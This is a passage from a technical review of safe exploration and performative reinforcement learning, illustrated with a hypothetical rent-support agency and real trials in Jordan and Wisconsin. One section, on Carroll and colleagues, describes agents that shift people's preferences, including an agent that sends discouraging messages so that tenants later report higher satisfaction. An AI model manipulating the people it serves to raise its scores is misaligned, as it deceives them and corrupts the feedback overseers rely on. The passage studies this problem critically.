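These methods all aim for a stable policy. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, give the first algorithm that provably reaches an approximately optimal policy in polynomial time, so the computation it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size and the required accuracy. The algorithm makes small random changes to its policy, compares the resulting values once the environment has responded, and moves in the direction that looks better. In their experiments, it was better than existing algorithms at finding the optimal policy.

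The proof requires the environment to respond smoothly. The agent also gets a bonus for acting randomly, and this bonus must outweigh the environment's response. With 300 states, four versions of the scheme and a γ of 0.99, no bonus is large enough unless ε_p is below about 2 × 10⁻¹³, which would mean landlords could hardly respond at all. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the algorithm may work without it. The proof also assumes that every policy reaches every state with at least some minimum frequency, which is awkward for a safety problem because one of the states in the agency's model is eviction.

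*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) drops the assumption that the environment responds smoothly. The learner draws one policy at random from a mixture at the start of each episode. It can get arbitrarily close to local stability, meaning no small change to its policies would help, but a very different policy might still be much better. To rule that out, Mandal has to assume a limit on how far transition probabilities can vary between policies. Even then, some gap can remain, and no algorithm that learns only from its own episodes can always remove it.

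The model also assumes that the environment responds only to the policy drawn, but landlords who knew the odds might respond to the lottery itself.

### The more an agent changes, the less it can be sure of

The agency might try its agent on some households before using it for everyone. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how well a model trained on such a sample works for the whole population when the sample, the population or both respond to it. They find that the more people in the sample change because of the model, the weaker the guarantee about how well it works for everyone else. In the worst case, the sample behaves as the model predicted and the rest of the population does the opposite.

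German employment records illustrate this. A job centre predicts who will stay unemployed and offers training to those at highest risk, which changes their chances of finding work. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) had a change in at least one recorded detail within 14 days. With 95% confidence, the model's average loss on the population exceeds its loss on the sample by at most 0.30. Of this, 0.01 comes from chance in drawing the sample and 0.29 from people's response. This limit is loose, because a model that gave everyone a 50% chance would have a loss of only 0.69.

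In a second exercise, they simulated giving training to between 1% and 50% of job seekers, and the guarantee weakened as the share rose. Both results concern upper limits on the error, so the actual error may be much smaller. Rodemann and colleagues suggest keeping the model that was trained before anyone responded, and using the later data to estimate how strongly people respond. The agency's trial would then also measure how landlords behave.

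### Certificates for a system that no longer exists

Suppose the agency raises the payment by £100, from £500 to £600, and landlords eventually raise rents by £60. Each month, rents move a tenth of the remaining way:

| Months after the increase | Rise in rent | What the tenant keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £6 | £94 |
| 3 | £16 | £84 |
| 12 | £43 | £57 |
| 24 | £55 | £45 |
| Eventually | £60 | £40 |

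A three-month trial would find an average gain of £89, more than twice the lasting gain. This problem differs from slow measurement, because every monthly figure is correct when the agency records it. Adding households would only narrow the confidence bounds around £89. SafeOpt would be especially slow to detect the error, because its safe set never shrinks.

The agency can't undo the trial just by cutting the payment back to £500, either. If rents are still £60 higher, each household has as much left after rent as it would have had on £440 before the trial. SafeOpt's first safe set ran from £450 to £550, so returning to £500 leaves tenants worse off than any payment in that set would have before the trial. Budgeted exploration and DOPE+ have the same weakness, since both rely on returning to a baseline policy whose results they treat as known.

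A small pilot avoids this damage but may never trigger the response. Suppose the rise in rents is proportional to the share of households that get the extra £100, and that every household in the city pays it. Compared with a city where nobody gets the increase, the monthly gains after rent are:

| Share of households with the increase | Recipients | Other households | Difference within the city |
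|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +£99.40 | −£0.60 | £100 |
| 25% | +£85 | −£15 | £100 |
| 50% | +£70 | −£30 | £100 |
| 75% | +£55 | −£45 | £100 |
| 100% | +£40 | None left | None |

A randomised trial within one city would find a benefit of £100 at every share below 100%, because the comparison group pays the higher rents too. The trial would correctly measure the difference between the two groups, but the agency wants to know what happens if everyone gets the increase.

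### Displacement in the French job market

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) measured this kind of effect in a programme that gave young, educated job seekers in France help with finding work. If a participant gets a job that another job seeker would otherwise have got, an ordinary trial counts a success although total employment hasn't changed.

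They therefore randomised twice. First, they randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of eligible job seekers to be offered help: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Then they drew lots within each market to decide who would get the offer. By comparing people without an offer in the treated markets with people in the 0% markets, they could see whether the programme harmed those it left out.

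After eight months, job seekers who had been offered help were significantly more likely to have a stable job than those who had not. But the gains were temporary, and they seem to have come partly at the expense of eligible job seekers who were not offered help. This displacement was strongest where jobs were scarce and where the job seekers competed mainly with other educated workers. The programme seems to have had very little net benefit.

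The design would carry over to rents, although the size of the effect won't. But the agency would need many separate rental markets, and it runs a scheme in only one city. It could vary the share between neighbourhoods, but if tenants and landlords move between them, the response in one will affect the others. The 100% neighbourhoods would also expose many households at once, which a cautious pilot tries to avoid.

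### Keeping harm below a limit while people respond

One method does limit harm at every step of learning in a performative environment. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, study a decision rule with a single adjustable threshold. They start from a setting that causes no loss, and loosen the threshold only if

estimated loss + margin for chance + τ × size of the change ≤ limit.

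The estimate uses data from the current setting, and the last term allows for people's response to the new one.

Suppose the agency wants at most 60 evictions a month among households on a new version, with nobody on it at the start. It now has 10% of its households (1,000) on the version, and 30 of them lose their homes each month. At the same rate, a share of x% would mean 3x evictions. If the margin for chance is 10 and landlords' response adds at most two evictions for each extra percentage point, the agency needs

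3x + 10 + 2(x − 10) ≤ 60,

so it can go up to 14%. Without the allowance for landlords, it would have gone to almost 17%. It then collects new data at 14% and repeats the calculation.

With high probability, the expected loss stays within the limit at every setting the method uses, and the final setting isn't much more cautious than necessary. Li and colleagues tested the method on real credit records with simulated applicants, who could make themselves look less risky when that would get them approved automatically. The final risk stayed within the limit whenever τ was at least as large as the true sensitivity, and also for some smaller values.

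The guarantee depends on τ being large enough, and they suggest choosing it from knowledge of the problem. As with SafeOpt's Lipschitz constant, trials can't prove that τ is large enough. If many landlords suddenly left when enrolment reached some level, the guarantee would fail at any modest τ.

The method also assumes that people have finished responding before the agency next collects data. If rents move a tenth of the remaining distance to their new level each month, 90% of the response takes 22 months, so the agency could expand the scheme only about once every two years.

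The guarantee covers one threshold and a loss that can only rise as the threshold loosens, not an MDP. The performative reinforcement learning methods described above work in MDPs, but their theorems are about reaching a stable or optimal policy and don't limit harm during learning. Chen and Huang's algorithm even has to run altered policies to find out how the environment responds.

### Agents that change what people want

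An agent can also affect the standard people judge it by. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this with a Dynamic Reward MDP, in which a person's reward function can change and the agent's actions can influence it.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he would rate this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates it at +100 each time. A system that maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step will always influence him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

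The rent agency could face this problem if its welfare scores came from tenants' reports of their satisfaction. Suppose the agent can send messages saying that most applicants get no help at all. Tenants resent the first message, and their average score drops from 0.60 to 0.50 for a month. After that they expect less and report 0.70 for the same homes. The average over a year is 0.68, so the agent learns to send the messages. A loss budget would permit this once the agency had built up enough of the budget to cover the first month's drop. Methods that learn what counts as harm from caseworkers' verdicts have a similar weakness if the agent can influence the caseworkers.

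An agent that looked only one month ahead would see the drop to 0.50 and not send the messages. Carroll and colleagues find that a short horizon can remove some incentives to influence people but create others. Judging everything by people's initial preferences doesn't solve the problem either. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing them to him forever. Likewise, a tenant who began with very low expectations would never get more than they first expected.

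Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whether a person's earlier preferences, later preferences or some combination should count. Each one either leads to undesirable influence or is so cautious that the agent may do nothing in many situations.

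## When does the value of information favour drastic experiments?

The agent that sent discouraging messages accepted one bad month in exchange for higher scores later. Similarly, an agent that maximises total welfare may run a trial that it expects to do harm, because it can use what it learns for years.

### What a lesson is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from being able to choose after learning something instead of before. If θ is the unknown fact and u(a, θ) is the welfare that results from choice a, it equals

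E[maxₐ u(a, θ)] − maxₐ E[u(a, θ)].

This can't be negative, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. It is zero if no result would change the choice.

Suppose a radical new scheme has a 10% chance of raising welfare by 0.05 per person and a 90% chance of lowering it by about 0.34. On average it would lower welfare by 0.30, so nobody would adopt it untested. A trial on 10,000 people would cost an expected 3,000 welfare points and show which case is true. Everyone else would then get the new scheme only if it was better, an expected gain of 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 each:

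| Population | Expected gain for everyone else | Expected cost to participants | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 450 | 3,000 | −2,550 |
| 610,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,950 | 3,000 | +1,950 |

The harm is the same in every row because it falls only on the participants, while the gain grows with the number of people who can use the lesson. The calculation doesn't include whether the participants agreed to take part.

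Extra years have the same effect as extra people. The rent agency has only 10,000 households, but if it put all of them in the trial for a month, every later month would bring an expected gain of 50 points. With a monthly discount factor of 0.99 and no end date, these gains add up to 50 × 0.99/0.01 = 4,950. The agent would put the whole city on the scheme even though it expected this to halve average welfare for a month. With a discount factor of 0.98, the gains would be worth only 2,450, and the agent wouldn't run the trial on the whole city.

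### Why larger changes teach more

Suppose the agency wants to know how much each pound of support affects welfare, and the effect is proportional to the size of the change. If n households get a change of u pounds, and individual scores have a standard deviation of σ, the estimate has a standard error of σ/(u√n). Doubling the change halves the error, so the agency needs only a quarter as many households for the same precision. With a σ of 0.2 and a target error of 0.0001 per pound, a trial of cuts would look like this:

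| Cut | Households needed | Total amount cut |
|---|---|---|
| £25 | 6,400 | £160,000 |
| £50 | 1,600 | £80,000 |
| £100 | 400 | £40,000 |

If harm is proportional to the cut, the most drastic trial does the least total harm, and an agent that adds up welfare will prefer to take £100 from 400 households. If harm grows with the square of the cut, all three trials do the same total harm. If it grows faster still, for example because a £100 cut leads to evictions, the mildest trial is best. The agent's preference for drastic trials therefore depends on how harm grows with the size of a change, and the agent may not know this before the trial. It also learns little about a £25 cut from a £100 cut if the response isn't proportional.

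### Acting to steer and acting to learn

Control engineers have studied this problem since about 1960. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) credits Feldbaum with observing that a controller of an uncertain process has to both steer the process and disturb it to find out how it responds. Feldbaum called this dual control.

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, give a small example. A controller has a dial for keeping a quantity near zero over two steps, while something else pushes that quantity upwards. The strength and direction of the dial's effect are unknown, and the best guess is that it has none. A controller that acts only on this guess leaves the dial alone in both steps and gets no information about its effect, with an average loss of 24.10. Turning the dial in the first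 step has no expected direct benefit, but it shows which way the dial works in time for the second step. With the best first turn, the average loss falls to 17.60.

In the other six cases that Bar-Shalom and Tse simulated, the controller had some idea of the dial's effect, so it had a reason to turn the dial even without trying to learn, and it learned as a side effect. In five of these cases, the best first turn was smaller than the one a controller would choose if it treated its guess as exact (1.63 instead of 2.53 in the first case). Turning a poorly understood dial a long way can do a lot of damage, so uncertainty is a reason for caution as well as for probing.

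Probing has no value if the controller's actions don't affect the accuracy of later estimates. For example, the agency doesn't need to experiment on its tenants to learn how cold winters affect arrears. But if it has only ever run the current scheme, it can't tell from its own records how a different scheme would affect them.

### Agents built to seek knowledge

Some researchers have designed agents whose only goal is to learn. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau proposed an agent that seeks to explore its world entirely instead of collecting rewards. According to *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), such agents differ from a Bayesian reward-maximiser only in their utility function.

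A knowledge-seeking agent's behaviour depends on how knowledge is defined. One version of the agent seeks observations it can't predict. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) points out that noise distracts this agent, which could watch coin flips forever. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) count an observation as knowledge only if it changes the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in. They show that their agent ignores noise and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps.

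That caution protects the agent's ability to learn, but it would not protect tenants. A household that permanently loses its home is in a trap, but the agent can keep learning from thousands of other households.

### Should a central bank experiment?

Economists have debated whether governments should experiment on purpose. Lucas wrote in 1981 that large-scale social experiments are "best admired at a distance", and that economists should have some confidence in a programme's parts before trying it on their neighbours. In 1998 Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve, also rejected experimenting on a real economy just to get better statistical estimates.

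In *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation*, Cogley, Colacito and Sargent (2007) calculated what a central bank would lose by following this advice. Their bank can't tell which of two models describes the American economy of the early 1960s. In the first, which they associate with Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, higher planned inflation lowers unemployment. In Lucas's model, only unexpected inflation does. The models fit the data from 1948 to 1963 almost equally well but call for very different policies.

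One extra percentage point of planned quarterly inflation lowers unemployment by about 0.28 points in the first model and not at all in the second. Random shocks typically move unemployment by about 0.55 points a quarter, so they easily hide the difference. The evidence from one quarter grows roughly with the square of the gap between the two predictions, which favours large policy changes.

The bank's loss each quarter is ½(U² + 0.1v²), where U is the gap between unemployment and its natural rate and v is planned inflation. Cogley and colleagues compare a passive bank with an experimenting one. Both update the probability of each model as data arrive. The passive bank plans as if its current beliefs will never change, while the experimenting bank takes future updates into account and so sometimes moves inflation partly to learn.

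In the 2005 draft of the article, Cogley and colleagues find that the experimenting bank does better by at most about 0.000025 in total discounted loss. That is roughly the loss from unemployment staying 0.05 percentage points away from its natural rate forever. Deliberate experiments also shorten the typical wait for the truth by only about 10%. If unemployment starts at its natural rate, the median number of quarters before the bank is about 99% sure of the right model is:

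| True model | Probability the bank first gives it | Experimenting bank | Passive bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuelson and Solow | 50% | 39 | 45 |
| Samuelson and Solow | 1% | 247 | 267 |
| Lucas | 50% | 87 | 93 |
| Lucas | 1% | 97 | 107 |

The gain is small because random shocks already provide what the 2007 article calls "ample unintentional experimentation". The best deliberate experiment is also mild. A central bank that begins to doubt the Samuelson-Solow model responds a little less strongly to unemployment instead of suddenly cutting inflation to zero.

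Experiments are worth more when a bank learns little from ordinary policy. A bank that leans towards Lucas's model keeps planned inflation near zero, so its own actions barely test the other model and it has to wait for lucky shocks, which explains the 60-year waits in the second row. Experimenting is also worth significantly more if the bank gives inflation ten times as much weight, because a passive bank then varies inflation less.

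These results support Lucas and Blinder only where natural variation is plentiful. The rent agency's caseworkers already pay some landlords directly, so its records contain something like unintentional experiments on direct payment, but none on a scheme that nobody has tried. The calculation also assumes only two models with exactly known coefficients, and Cogley and colleagues acknowledge that broader doubts would make the bank's problem much harder.

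They offer another argument for Lucas's side, which is that the best experiment is very hard to compute. Many badly designed experiments would do worse than the passive policy.

### When a Bayesian agent stops exploring

An agent that weighs information properly may decide it has explored enough. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of ½. A risky action gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that this date never comes. The agent initially assigns a 25% probability to the risky action already working, and smaller probabilities to later dates. Its discount factor is 0.9.

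On a scale where a reward of 1 forever is worth 1, always playing safe is worth 0.5. If the agent tries the risky action once at the start and goes back to the safe one if it fails, the plan is worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

so the agent should explore. Now suppose it tries the risky action at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the action will never work is now 102/103, and one more try is worth at most

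102/103 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455.

This is below 0.5, so the agent stops. Because it may miss a large reward at step 5,000, it isn't asymptotically optimal. The theorem that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated therefore doesn't apply to it. Cohen and colleagues note that AIXI, the theoretical ideal of a Bayesian reward-maximiser, may stop exploring in the same way.

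This protection depends on the agent's beliefs and patience. In the example, a single try is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This threshold is about 9% when γ is 0.9 but only 1% when γ is 0.99. The agent also continues until further trials no longer seem worthwhile, and it may do a lot of harm before then.

### Small trials in sequence

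The agency can often get the same information with a much smaller expected loss. If welfare scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, a trial of the radical scheme on 100 independent households has a standard error of 0.02, which is small enough to distinguish a gain of 0.05 from a loss of 0.34. The expected loss falls from 3,000 points to 30, so the trial is worthwhile even for a population of 100,000, where the information is worth about 500 points. If the agency still wanted a trial on 10,000 people, it would need to run it only if the small trial had gone well, which has a one in ten chance of happening.

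The value of information favours a drastic trial mainly when a small one wouldn't reveal the effect being studied. This can happen when the effect appears only at scale, for example when rents rise in proportion to the share of households that get more support.

Small steps also don't remove the danger if there is an unknown tipping point. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) models someone who uses up a resource that suffers irreversible damage below some unknown level. As long as reserves stay above their historic minimum, the user doesn't risk crossing the tipping point but learns nothing more about where it is. Each new minimum brings information but could also cause the damage. The agency would be in the same position if landlords would leave for good once enrolment in a scheme passed some unknown level.

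### What waiting is worth

The prospect of learning more can be a reason to delay an irreversible change. Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced this idea, which economists call quasi-option value, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain it with a two-period model in *Quasi-Option Value*.

Suppose that once the agency pays all landlords directly, it can never go back. The change would raise welfare by 0.02 per household this year. Afterwards it would bring either a gain of 0.10, with a probability of 70%, or a loss of 0.20. The agency can change now or decide next year:

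| Choice | Expected gain per household |
|---|---|
| Change now | 0.02 + 0.07 − 0.06 = 0.03 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then decide | 0.07 − 0.06 = 0.01 |
| Wait, learn the answer, then decide | 0.07 |

An agency that ignored the chance of learning more would compare 0.03 with 0.01 and change now. If the answer will arrive by next year, the agency should wait. The quasi-option value is the difference between the last two rows, 0.06. Irreversibility doesn't rule out changing now, though. If the first-year gain were above 0.06 instead of 0.02, the agency should change now even if the answer will arrive by next year.

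The argument assumes that the agency will learn the answer whether or not it acts. If it can learn the answer only by making the change, Fisher and Hanemann agree that the case for making some change gets stronger. How much change is justified depends on how quickly it produces information. If switching 1% of households is enough to learn the answer, the agency can switch them now and decide about the rest next year, for an average gain of almost 0.07. If it has to switch everyone, waiting is worth 0.01 and changing now is worth 0.03, so the agency should switch the whole city now.

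Fisher and Hanemann think learning without acting is often the more relevant case. An oil company has to drill to find out what is under the sea, but biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone cutting it down. The agency should therefore look for studies of other cities' landlords before treating its own tenants as the only source of evidence.

### Learning about a dangerous technology

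Recent economic models of artificial intelligence support opposite conclusions about how fast to proceed, largely because they make different assumptions about where information comes from. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023), society learns by waiting. A new technology may lead to a disaster, after which some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely one seems. If the initial probability of a disaster is 10%, and a disaster that is coming would arrive at a rate of 10% a year, the probability falls to about 4% after ten years without one.

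It is then best to adopt the technology gradually, usually speeding up later. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster growth is a reason for slower adoption after an initial period. The potential damage grows too, while a short delay forgoes little compared with the very large benefits still to come.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harm shows itself only through use. Adoption x, between 0 and 1, brings a benefit of b per unit in each of two periods, and also damage of d per unit if the technology is harmful. The chance of discovering the harm in time for the second period is x. If μ is the probability of harm and δ the discount factor, full adoption of a technology that society can later abandon is worth

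b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b.

Take b = 1, d = 3, μ = 0.36 and δ = 0.9. Full adoption has an expected loss of 0.08 in the first period but a total expected value of about +0.50, so a planner who expects net harm should still adopt fully to find out whether harm occurs. If adoption is irreversible, full adoption is worth about −0.15, while adopting 44% in the first period and expanding if no harm appears is worth about +0.05. A pessimistic planner may therefore experiment even when adoption is irreversible, but on a smaller scale.

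Both models weigh harm against benefits, and in both, some risk of harm is worth taking. Neither includes a separate limit on the harm caused by learning.

### Which constraints remove the incentive?

Most safe exploration methods leave the value of information in the agent's objective and restrict the actions the agent can take to gain that information. A loss budget may delay a drastic trial without preventing it. For example, after nine months on the current scheme, the agency's 10% budget would let the agent put the whole city on the radical scheme for a month.

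A monthly limit on expected evictions is stricter, because the agent can't carry over unused allowance. With no data on a new scheme, such a limit restricted the agency to 51 households. But the agent still gains from every extra household it can test, so it will tend to use all 51 places, much as SafeOpt tends to test at the edge of its safe set. It also gains from anything that lowers *recorded* evictions, because that allows more trials.

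An agent that plans with fixed beliefs, like the passive bank, has no incentive to experiment. It learns from whatever happens but never expects to learn, so it counts the radical scheme's expected loss of 3,000 points but no benefit from the information it would provide. How much worse the agent does as a result depends on how much it would learn by accident. The difference was tiny for the central bank, but in the dial example, never probing raised the cost from 17.60 to 24.10.

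Shortening the agent's horizon is a less satisfactory remedy. A discount factor below about 0.984 makes the radical trial unattractive, but a scheme with a larger possible gain would still be attractive. An agent that looked only one month ahead would have no use for information, and it would also ignore any eviction that came later. Mentee still values information but lets a mentor choose the exploratory actions.

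Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, show that limiting how fast a firm scales up a technology can be enough even if the firm still has an incentive to go faster. In their model, nobody can scale the technology back, and both use and time reveal its dangers. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it bears less of the harm or gets more of the gain than society does. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology itself, given what it knows, and forbids the firm to go faster. It revises this cap as evidence arrives.

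They prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case result across everything the firm might privately learn or prefer. If the firm stays below the cap, it does so because it has received bad news or wants to wait for more information, and society benefits from that caution too. In the rent scheme, the equivalent cap would limit how many households the agent may enrol each month, and would be set by someone who fully accounts for the harm evictions cause. The proof covers only agents whose rewards rise and fall with society's, which excludes an agent that seeks knowledge for its own sake.

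## How far do the guarantees carry over to social programmes?

Most of these methods have been tried only on robots, in simulators or on old records. Two studies of real public programmes used closely related methods. One was a trial of help for job seekers in Jordan, and the other examined a tool that advises judges in Wisconsin.

### Job-search help in Jordan

*An adaptive targeted field experiment* (Caria, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) tested three kinds of help on 3,770 job seekers in three Jordanian cities in 2019. About 44% were Syrian refugees and the rest Jordanians. Some participants got cash worth about $92, some information about job interviews and workers' rights, and others a planning calendar with text-message reminders. A control group got only the leaflet and small payment that everyone received.

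An algorithm changed the share of people assigned to each option as results came in. It sorted participants into 16 groups by nationality, sex, schooling and work experience. For each group it calculated the probability p that an option was the best of the four, then assigned people to that option with probability

0.8p + 0.05.

An option that looked hopeless still went to 5% of new participants, and a clear winner went to at most 85%.

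The 5% minimum lets researchers measure the effect of every option, but it doesn't limit harm. If one option had been harmful, the algorithm would still have assigned it to at least about 190 of the 3,770 participants. A method for limiting harm would need a maximum share of participants for each untested option.

The algorithm learned from a short phone call six weeks after each person enrolled, which asked only about paid work. By that measure, 4.9% of the control group had jobs and no option made a clear difference. Adapting the shares raised employment by only about 0.2 percentage points compared with equal shares. Longer interviews later gave different results for the cash grant:

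| Time since the grant | Effect on Syrians' employment | Effect on Jordanians' employment |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | +1.3 points | −0.1 points |
| Two months | +5.2 points | −0.7 points |
| Four months | +3.8 points | −2.5 points |

Only the two later figures for Syrians were statistically significant. Caria and colleagues think many refugees didn't mention informal jobs to the stranger who called at six weeks, but did in the later interviews, when they spoke to the staff who had enrolled them. The algorithm was therefore learning from a measure that missed much of the benefit. In a simulation that used two-month employment instead, 13.4% of participants found work, compared with 12.4% under equal shares and 11.2% in the control group.

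In *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026) reanalysed the data without assuming a single best way to match people to options. Their estimates are generally more conservative but confirm that matching the help to the person improves employment among the Syrians.

### Pre-trial risk in Wisconsin

In 2017, Dane County in Wisconsin decided to introduce a risk-assessment tool for people awaiting trial and to test it in a randomised experiment (A2J Lab, *Abbreviated Dane County A2JLab PSA DMF Summary Report*, 2024). The tool makes recommendations about bail and supervision, which the judge may ignore. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) used 1,891 cases from this experiment to look for better rules. A single judge handled all of them and saw the tool's output in 948, chosen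 at random.

One part of the tool adds up points for risk factors such as past convictions. It flags anyone with four or more points as likely to commit a violent crime if released. The researchers asked whether four was the right threshold. They couldn't use importance weighting to answer this, because it divides by the probability that the old rule would have made the alternative decision. That probability is zero, since the rule flags everyone with four points and nobody with three.

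Ben-Michael and colleagues extrapolate instead. They compare cases in which the judge did and didn't see the tool's output, and assume that the effect of a flag changes by at most a fixed amount from one point total to the next, with a similar assumption for the effect of having no flag. This gives a range of possible results for each threshold. Their method chooses the threshold whose worst possible result is best, and keeps the existing one unless another does better by that measure. If the assumptions hold, the new rule is probably no worse than the old one, apart from a margin of error that shrinks with more data. They set the confidence level at 80%.

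Whether a rule is "no worse" depends on how the policymaker weighs violent crime against flags, which may lead to the detention of people presumed innocent. If one new violent crime counts as much as u flags, removing a flag is worthwhile when it raises the chance of a violent crime by less than 1/u. With a u of 7, this threshold is about 14 percentage points, so a rule can be "safe" in this sense and still increase violent crime.

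For values of u up to 7, the data supported raising the threshold to at least six points, which would remove 95% of the flags. This held even with smoothness limits ten times as loose as the smallest ones the data allowed. For higher values of u, the result depended on those limits, and the method sometimes kept the threshold at four.

The study found that showing the judge the tool's output had no meaningful effect on violent crime, except for arrestees with six points. One possible reason is that the judge took little notice of the output. The data provided little information about the other parts of the tool.

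### Newer trials and a comparison with engineering

Other social programmes have since tested algorithms in the field. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, report that matching by AI helped refugees find work. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) explains that wider use is difficult because organisations want to be confident that an adaptive trial will beat their existing design, which is hard to establish without running one, and early exploration can make results worse. The paper proposes using data from completed trials to predict whether an adaptive one would help.

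Neither the Jordan trial nor the Wisconsin study limited harm while an algorithm was learning. Wendl and colleagues' test of SOOPER on a remote-controlled car comes much closer to safe exploration. The car had a fallback policy, and the researchers could measure harm during each run and start again afterwards.

Medical trials have a simpler safeguard. As Caria and colleagues note, researchers must stop a trial if it becomes evident that a new treatment severely harms patients. Stopping limits further exposure, but it happens only after enough patients have been harmed to make the danger evident.

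### An audit of the rent-support example

The rent agency would have to satisfy different assumptions for each method:

| Method | What would have to be true | Could the agency know it? | What remains if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained MDP | The count includes every lost home, and the current scheme's eviction rate stays at 2.0% | Partly, from audits and past records | At best, a limit on recorded evictions |
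| Shield | The model includes every way a household can lose its home, with the right ranges of probabilities | Not for a version nobody has run | Rules about the agency's own conduct, such as a visit within ten days of an eviction notice |
| Growing safe set | A £1 change in the payment changes average welfare by at most 0.001 | Roughly, between the cut-offs for other benefits | Small first steps, but no minimum level of welfare |
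| Loss budget | Trials do no lasting damage, and the current scheme still averages 0.60 | Only by following households for a long time | A cap on early enrolment of 1,000 households a month |
| Test on old records | The records include everything that influenced caseworkers' choices | Only where a lottery decided | A reason to run a trial, possibly of the wrong version |
| Asking a mentor | Caseworkers almost never choose a disastrous action | For familiar cases | A person who is responsible for each unfamiliar step |
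| Performative risk control | Landlords respond no more strongly than assumed, and have finished responding | Not before the first large change | Gradual expansion, which leaves time to notice problems |

Most of the entries that remain in the last column are limits on the agency's own actions, such as how many households it enrols and how quickly it expands. The agency can enforce these limits whatever tenants and landlords do, but the promises about welfare and evictions depend on facts it doesn't control.

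Experts can supply some of the missing knowledge, but the Jordan trial suggests that they are better at ranking options than at putting numbers on them. The median forecast among local staff was that 20% of people who got cash would have a job after six weeks, but the measured figure was about 5.5%. The staff correctly predicted that cash would work best. Similarly, caseworkers might know which of two schemes is riskier but be unable to give a reliable smoothness constant.

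The confidence level in a theorem applies only if the theorem's assumptions hold. If the agency is 80% sure that they do, a 95% guarantee supports an overall confidence of only 0.80 × 0.95 = 76%. Raising the guarantee to 99% requires more data but increases overall confidence only to 79%. The agency would do better to spend the effort checking the assumptions.

### Who bears the harm?

A limit on an average can hide harm to one group. Four months after the cash grant in Jordan, the estimated effect on employment was +3.8 points for Syrians and −2.5 for Jordanians. Weighted by the number of participants, the average is about +0.3, so an algorithm that tracked only average employment would register a small gain and miss the difference between the groups. The Jordanian figure may be due to chance. Jordanians' well-being also rose, and Caria and colleagues suggest that the cash may have let some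 of them turn down bad jobs. The safety guarantee in the Wisconsin study also applies to an average over all arrestees, so a rule could meet it and still make things worse for some groups.

The rent agency could set a separate limit for each of 20 neighbourhoods of 500 households each. Even if the true eviction rate were 2.0% everywhere, random variation would push each neighbourhood above 2.5% in about one month in five, and at least one neighbourhood above it in about 99% of months. The agency would therefore have to limit the estimated underlying rate instead of the monthly count. This requires about 2,100 household-months of data per neighbourhood, which would take more than four months to collect even if every household were on the new version.

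Pooling data reduces this burden but can conceal the harm the agency is looking for. The Jordan algorithm estimated each group's results partly from those of other groups, which is sensible when a group is small. Suppose one neighbourhood has an eviction rate of 6% on a new version and the others have 2%. If the model weights both figures equally, it will estimate 4% for the first neighbourhood.

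Loss budgets have a similar problem, because they add up welfare across people. The agency's budget requires an average of 0.54. It could keep 9,000 households on the current scheme at 0.60 and leave the same 1,000 households at 0 every month:

(9,000 × 0.60 + 1,000 × 0) / 10,000 = 0.54.

This would never break the budget.

The agency could instead give each household its own budget. Nine months on the current scheme would then offset one worst-case month, so each household could spend one month in ten on a trial. The agency could still include 1,000 households in trials each month, but it would have to rotate them. StepMix works similarly if each episode is one household's year. With rotation, no household stays on a new version long enough for the agency to measure its effects over a year. The household budget also lets good months offset bad ones, although nine ordinary months don't make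 up for an eviction in the tenth.

### When the existing policy does harm

Many of these methods treat the existing policy as safe. The agency's current scheme leads to 200 evictions a month, and a new policy can pass a "no worse" test while leading to just as many. Suppose a new version would cut the eviction rate from 2% to 1.5%, but the agency takes a year to collect enough evidence to adopt it. During that year, 600 more households lose their homes than would have under the new version, and this doesn't violate the safety constraint.

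In the Wisconsin study, the method keeps the existing flag when the effect of changing it is uncertain. This is cautious about violent crime but not about needless detention. Ben-Michael and colleagues say that they define safety by the policymaker's values, and that this implies nothing about safety for people who weigh the outcomes differently. They also show that the gap between their safe rule and the best rule may persist however much data they collect, because the tool always treats the same case in the same way and so no one can learn from its records what the alternative would have done.

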